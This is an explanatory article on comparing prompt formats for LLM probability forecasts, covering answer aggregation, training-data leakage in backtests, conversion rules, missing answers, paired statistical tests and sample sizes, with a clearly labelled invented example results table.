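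The plain average is a good default. The median lacks the average's guarantee, but a single gross error affects it less. If four answers are 20% and the fifth is 80% because the model forecast the opposite event, the average is 32% and the median is 20%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used the median of five answers on 965 questions, which lowered the Brier score of a model trained on that score from 0.1655 to 0.1610. When one answer is far from the rest, its reasoning is worth reading before choosing either method.

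Cost is rarely an obstacle to collecting several answers for a single forecast. In Potash's experiment, an answer cost about a quarter of a cent from GPT-6.1 Sol at a discounted batch price and about 4 cents from Grok 4.7 at full price, so five would cost about 1 cent from Sol and 22 cents from Grok. Web searches and long news articles cost extra. Running one search and reusing the results saves money, but the answers will all lack whatever the search missed. If the budget allows ten answers, five from each of two dissimilar models are probably better than ten from one.

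## Testing formats on your own questions

Most published comparisons of formats used models that are now old, or questions unlike the ones a given user will ask. Someone who forecasts regularly can compare formats on their own kind of question instead. The test has seven steps:

1. Collect questions whose outcomes no model in the test can know, each with a written rule for how it resolves.
2. Write every question in each candidate format, with the same evidence and the same instruction about reasoning.
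3. Fix the conversion rules, the treatment of missing answers and the smallest difference that would matter.
4. Ask every question in every format, each in a new conversation and all on the same day.
5. Have a program convert the answers to probabilities, and count the refusals and unreadable replies.
6. When the questions resolve, compare the formats' scores question by question.
7. Test the winner again on new questions.

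The third step has to come before any answers arrive, because afterward it is easy to justify the rule that favors the format you prefer. Jhang published the hypotheses, the rules for missing answers and the smallest effects of interest before the main data collection.

### Questions the model can't already know

The safest questions are those that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench (Karger and colleagues) uses only such questions and scores the forecasts as the events resolve. In the unemployment example, a user could get several hundred questions within a few months by adding weekly unemployment insurance claims, monthly inflation and job growth.

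Testing on past questions is quicker, but it is only fair if the model's training data ended before the outcomes. The data may run past the published end date. OpenAI gives October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the model answered that it had no knowledge of later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that when the prompt gave November 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. It is safer to use questions resolved after the model's release, because it can't have trained on anything later.

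Even a partial memory of the outcome distorts the scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is how far the leaked information pulls the forecast toward the outcome. The Brier score is then (1 − w)² times the honest one, so a model that goes only halfway (w = 0.5) already cuts its score by 75%.

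Leakage can hide a real difference between formats or create a false one. Suppose the honest forecasts in two formats are 35% and 40%, and the event did not happen. The Brier scores should differ by 0.0375, but if both formats give the remembered outcome a weight of w = 0.5, they differ by only 0.0094. If both honest forecasts are 35% but w is 0.5 in one format and 0.3 in the other, the first scores better by 0.029 only because it brings out more of the memory. Zhang and Stadie also trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of past questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which is more than many format effects.

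Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff does not reveal the problem. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061, probably because models know more about the period close to their cutoff.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows someone is scoring the question in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Every question should therefore have an end date that has passed, whichever way it resolved.

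Web search causes a third kind of leak, because date filters are unreliable. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from after a given day. It is better to save the evidence on the day of the forecast and put the same text in every prompt.

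### Conversion rules that favor one format

A comparison needs all answers on one scale. These rules would work for the December question:

| Format | Answer | Rule | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct number | 35% | Use as given | 35% |
| Frequency format | 35 out of 100 | Divide | 35% |
| Binned forecast | 8%, 20%, 37%, 23%, 12% | Add the bins above 4.0% | 35% |
| Verbal label | Unlikely | Middle of the ODNI range, 20–45% | 32.5% |
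| Bets | Accepts at 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, declines at 1 to 1 | Middle of the remaining range, 33.3–50% | 41.7% |

All five answers could come from a forecaster who believes the probability is 35%, but the last rule moves the forecast by 6.7 percentage points. If 35% is right, that error adds 0.0044 to the expected Brier score. The loss comes from offering too few bets, but a user could easily conclude that models are bad at betting.

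A simple check is to apply the same rule to the direct numbers. If the program replaces every direct number between 33.3% and 50% with 41.7%, and does the same for the other ranges, the direct numbers become as coarse as the bets. Any remaining difference between the two comes from the model's choices. The same check works for verbal labels. A user who fits a table of words to outcomes should use questions outside the test, or the labels will have an unfair advantage.

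Kim and Kang's experiment shows how much a measurement choice can matter. They kept the answers the same and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. With the bare question, the gap in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.304. Changing the text shifted this gap by an average of 0.287, while changing the formula for calibration error shifted it by at most 0.027.

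Kim and Kang's experiments covered factual questions, mostly on small open models, and none of the models reasoned before answering. But the practical advice to test the exact prompt that will be used, and to save all of it with the results, probably carries over. A correction worked out under one prompt may fail under another. Kim and Kang also repeated their main analysis without the 331 of 19,604 answers for which the program had used a fallback rule to find the probability, and the result barely changed. Any user can easily run the same check.

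### Refusals and unreadable answers

Formats differ in how often they produce no usable answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, 419 of 15,200 forecasts were missing. GPT-4o refused most often, in 4.3% of cases. One prompt, which told models to abstain if they couldn't forecast a question, accounted for 38% of the refusals.

The frequency prompt had 370 usable comparisons with the control out of a possible 400, while many other prompts had 391. If the extra missing questions were unusually hard, the prompt's measured average improvement would be too large.

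The main comparison should use only the questions that every format answered. The user can then repeat it with 50% in place of each missing answer. If the ranking changes, it depends on how missing answers are handled. Filling gaps with a market price, as Karger and colleagues do for market questions, is fine when almost nothing is missing. In a test of formats, though, it could improve a format's score when the format fails to produce an answer, because the market may be more accurate than the model.

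### Comparing question by question

Some questions are much harder than others, and this variation affects all formats alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one format's score from the other's on each question, which removes most of the variation.

In the 38-prompt study, individual Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the difference between two scores on unrelated questions has a variance of 0.16² + 0.16² = 0.051. The differences between the frequency prompt's score and the control's score on the same question had a standard deviation of 0.114, a variance of 0.013. Giving each format its own questions would therefore take about four times as many questions per format to reach the same precision as testing both formats on the same questions.

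For the same reason, one format can be better than another even when the error bars on their scores overlap. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the outcome than a rival. The first forecaster is better on every question, but the separate intervals for their two scores would probably overlap.

### How many questions the test needs

The number of independent pairs of scores needed is

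n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ.

We can estimate s from the 38-prompt study. The frequency prompt's estimated effect of −0.014 with z = −2.56 implies a standard error of 0.014/2.56, or about 0.0055. Four models and 100 questions give roughly 400 pairs, so s is about 0.109. For a difference of 0.005, n = 7.84 × 0.109² / 0.005², or about 3,700 pairs.

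| Difference in Brier score to detect | Error that would cause it (points) | Independent pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 4.5 | 23,000 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 3,700 |
| 0.010 | 10.0 | 930 |
| 0.020 | 14.1 | 230 |

The middle column shows how far off one format's forecasts would have to be if the other's were exactly right. With 400 pairs, the 38-prompt study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.015, slightly more than the largest improvement it found.

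These figures are too low if the pairs are not independent. When an unexpected event happens, the format that gave it a higher probability gains on that question with all four models. If the differences for two models on the same question have correlation ρ, a test with m models needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs. With four models and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so detecting a difference of 0.005 takes about 7,100 pairs, or 1,800 questions. If ρ is 1, the extra models add nothing and the test needs 3,700 questions.

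Results on related questions are not independent. For example, the answers to "above 4.0%", "above 4.1%" and "above 4.2%" all depend on one unemployment figure. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Reaching the precision implied by the smaller figure would take nine times as many questions. Repeated answers to one question are not independent either. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, handles both cases by resampling whole groups of related results instead of single answers. For economic questions, a group would be all the answers to questions that depend on one data release.

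A test of a newer model may need fewer questions, because s depends on how far apart the formats' answers are. For forecasts p and q and outcome y, the difference in score is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y).

If the true probability is r, the standard deviation of this difference is 2|p − q|√(r(1 − r)). With forecasts of 35% and 40% and a true probability of 35%, it is 0.048, less than half the value above. Detecting an average difference of 0.005 would then take about 700 questions. But the average difference in this example is only 0.0025, because one forecast is exactly right and the other is 5 points off, and detecting that takes about 2,900 questions. A trial run on 50 questions shows how far apart the formats' answers are before any outcome is known. If the formats usually agree within 2 points, the user can choose by convenience and skip the test.

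### What to check before the outcomes arrive

Three checks give quicker results, though each can mislead. Checking coherence is the fastest, and in Andrews and Sarkar's study it distinguished between models much better than the Brier score did. But a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Coherence is also an unfair way to rank formats, because a single binned forecast can't contradict itself once its bins add up to 100%. Coherence is most useful for comparing two versions of the same format.

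Measures of stability favor coarse formats. A model whose estimate moves between 25% and 40% will answer "unlikely" every time, so a seven-word scale will look steadier than percentages.

Until a question resolves, comparing forecasts with a market price comes closest to scoring them against the outcome. ForecastBench scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. If the price were the true probability, this would remove the effect of luck from the score, and a forecast of 40% would score exactly 0.0025 worse than one of 35% on every question with a price of 35%.

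Market prices can be wrong, though. If the price is 45% and the true probability is 35%, a format that gives 42% gets a better score against the price than one that gives 36%. Agreement with the market also can't show that a format beats the market. A model that finds the price through a search can copy it, so the prompts and saved evidence should leave prices out.

### The best of many prompts

The more formats a user tries, the better the best one tends to look by chance. If four alternatives are all exactly as good as the direct number and the standard error is 0.004, the best will typically seem better by about 0.003. A common remedy is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, does this and then uses smaller multipliers for the others. With five comparisons, keeping the same 80% chance of detection takes about 50% more questions.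 *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends question-by-question comparison to more than two systems.

Testing on new questions is a better protection. In June 2025, Wilson published early results from an automated search for forecasting prompts at Metaculus. The search chose prompts on one set of questions, and Wilson tested the top two on 230 others. The control prompt already asked for the time left, the status quo and a scenario for each outcome. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 were longer and had the model argue against its own view.

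In the table, always answering 50% scores 0, and repeating Metaculus's community forecast scores 38.8, the maximum. The margins are 90% intervals.

| Model | Control | First optimized prompt | Second optimized prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

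The two best prompts from the search on GPT-4.1 also beat the control on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than the control on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who switches models should therefore repeat the test, even if a prompt clearly did best on the old model.

Wilson had not yet run question-by-question statistics, so some of these differences may be noise. The score also measures closeness to the community forecast, not to the outcome. A prompt could score well by making a weak model's forecasts more like the crowd's, which is useful, but the score can't show whether a prompt makes forecasts better than the crowd's.

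### Format or extra reasoning?

A new format often changes how much the model writes before it answers. In the 38-prompt study, asking a frequency question before the percentage improved the score by an estimated 0.014, compared with 0.011 for asking for step-by-step reasoning and 0.009 for asking for pros and cons. None of these gains was significant in the main analysis, but their similar size suggests that the frequency counts themselves may have contributed little.

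Four prompts can separate the effect of the format from the effect of reasoning. Two ask for a direct number and two ask for a count, each with and without an instruction to reason first. If the count beats the direct number only when the direct number comes without reasoning, the format is not the cause. For models with hidden reasoning, the user should keep the effort setting the same and record how much reasoning each format uses. A format that helps only because it makes the model reason longer may still be worth using, but asking for more reasoning before a direct number is simpler.

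### Reading the results

Suppose a user tests five formats on 400 questions about economic data, like the one about December unemployment. The questions come from 100 releases, all published after the model came out. The user asks everything twice, scores the first answers and calculates the intervals by resampling whole releases. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| Format | Readable answers | Brier score on the 370 questions all formats answered | Difference from direct number (95% interval) | Average change on repeating (points) | Words of reasoning |
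| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct number | 398 | 0.190 | – | 2.3 | 410 |
| Frequency format | 396 | 0.188 | −0.002 (−0.008 to +0.004) | 2.6 | 430 |
| Binned forecast | 391 | 0.184 | −0.006 (−0.013 to +0.001) | 2.0 | 690 |
| Verbal label | 399 | 0.204 | +0.014 (+0.005 to +0.023) | 1.2 | 400 |
| Bets | 381 | 0.195 | +0.005 (−0.003 to +0.013) | 5.8 | 420 |

The difference column matters most. Verbal labels are clearly worse than direct numbers, and the difference remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. Perfect use of the seven-term scale would lose only about 0.003, so most of the 0.014 difference must come from the model choosing poor terms or from the conversion table. Labels also change least when the user repeats the question, but any coarse scale would have that effect.

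The binned forecast has the best score, but the interval for its advantage includes zero. Detecting a difference of 0.006 with 80% power would take about 1,000 questions of this kind. The model also wrote far more before giving its bins, so the next test should include a prompt that tells the model to consider every possible rate before giving a direct number.

For the frequency format, the interval makes a gain of more than 0.008 unlikely, and a smaller one may not be worth pursuing. The bets need a closer look before the user rejects them, because they have the most unreadable answers and the 0.005 difference could come entirely from the wide ranges between bets. The check with converted direct numbers would show whether it does.

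The table omits the December question because it resolves on 8 January. Its outcome will provide almost no evidence about which format is better. Whichever that is, the bets' 41.7% will score better than the direct number's 35% if the rate is above 4.0% (0.340 against 0.423). If it is not, the direct number will score better (0.123 against 0.174).
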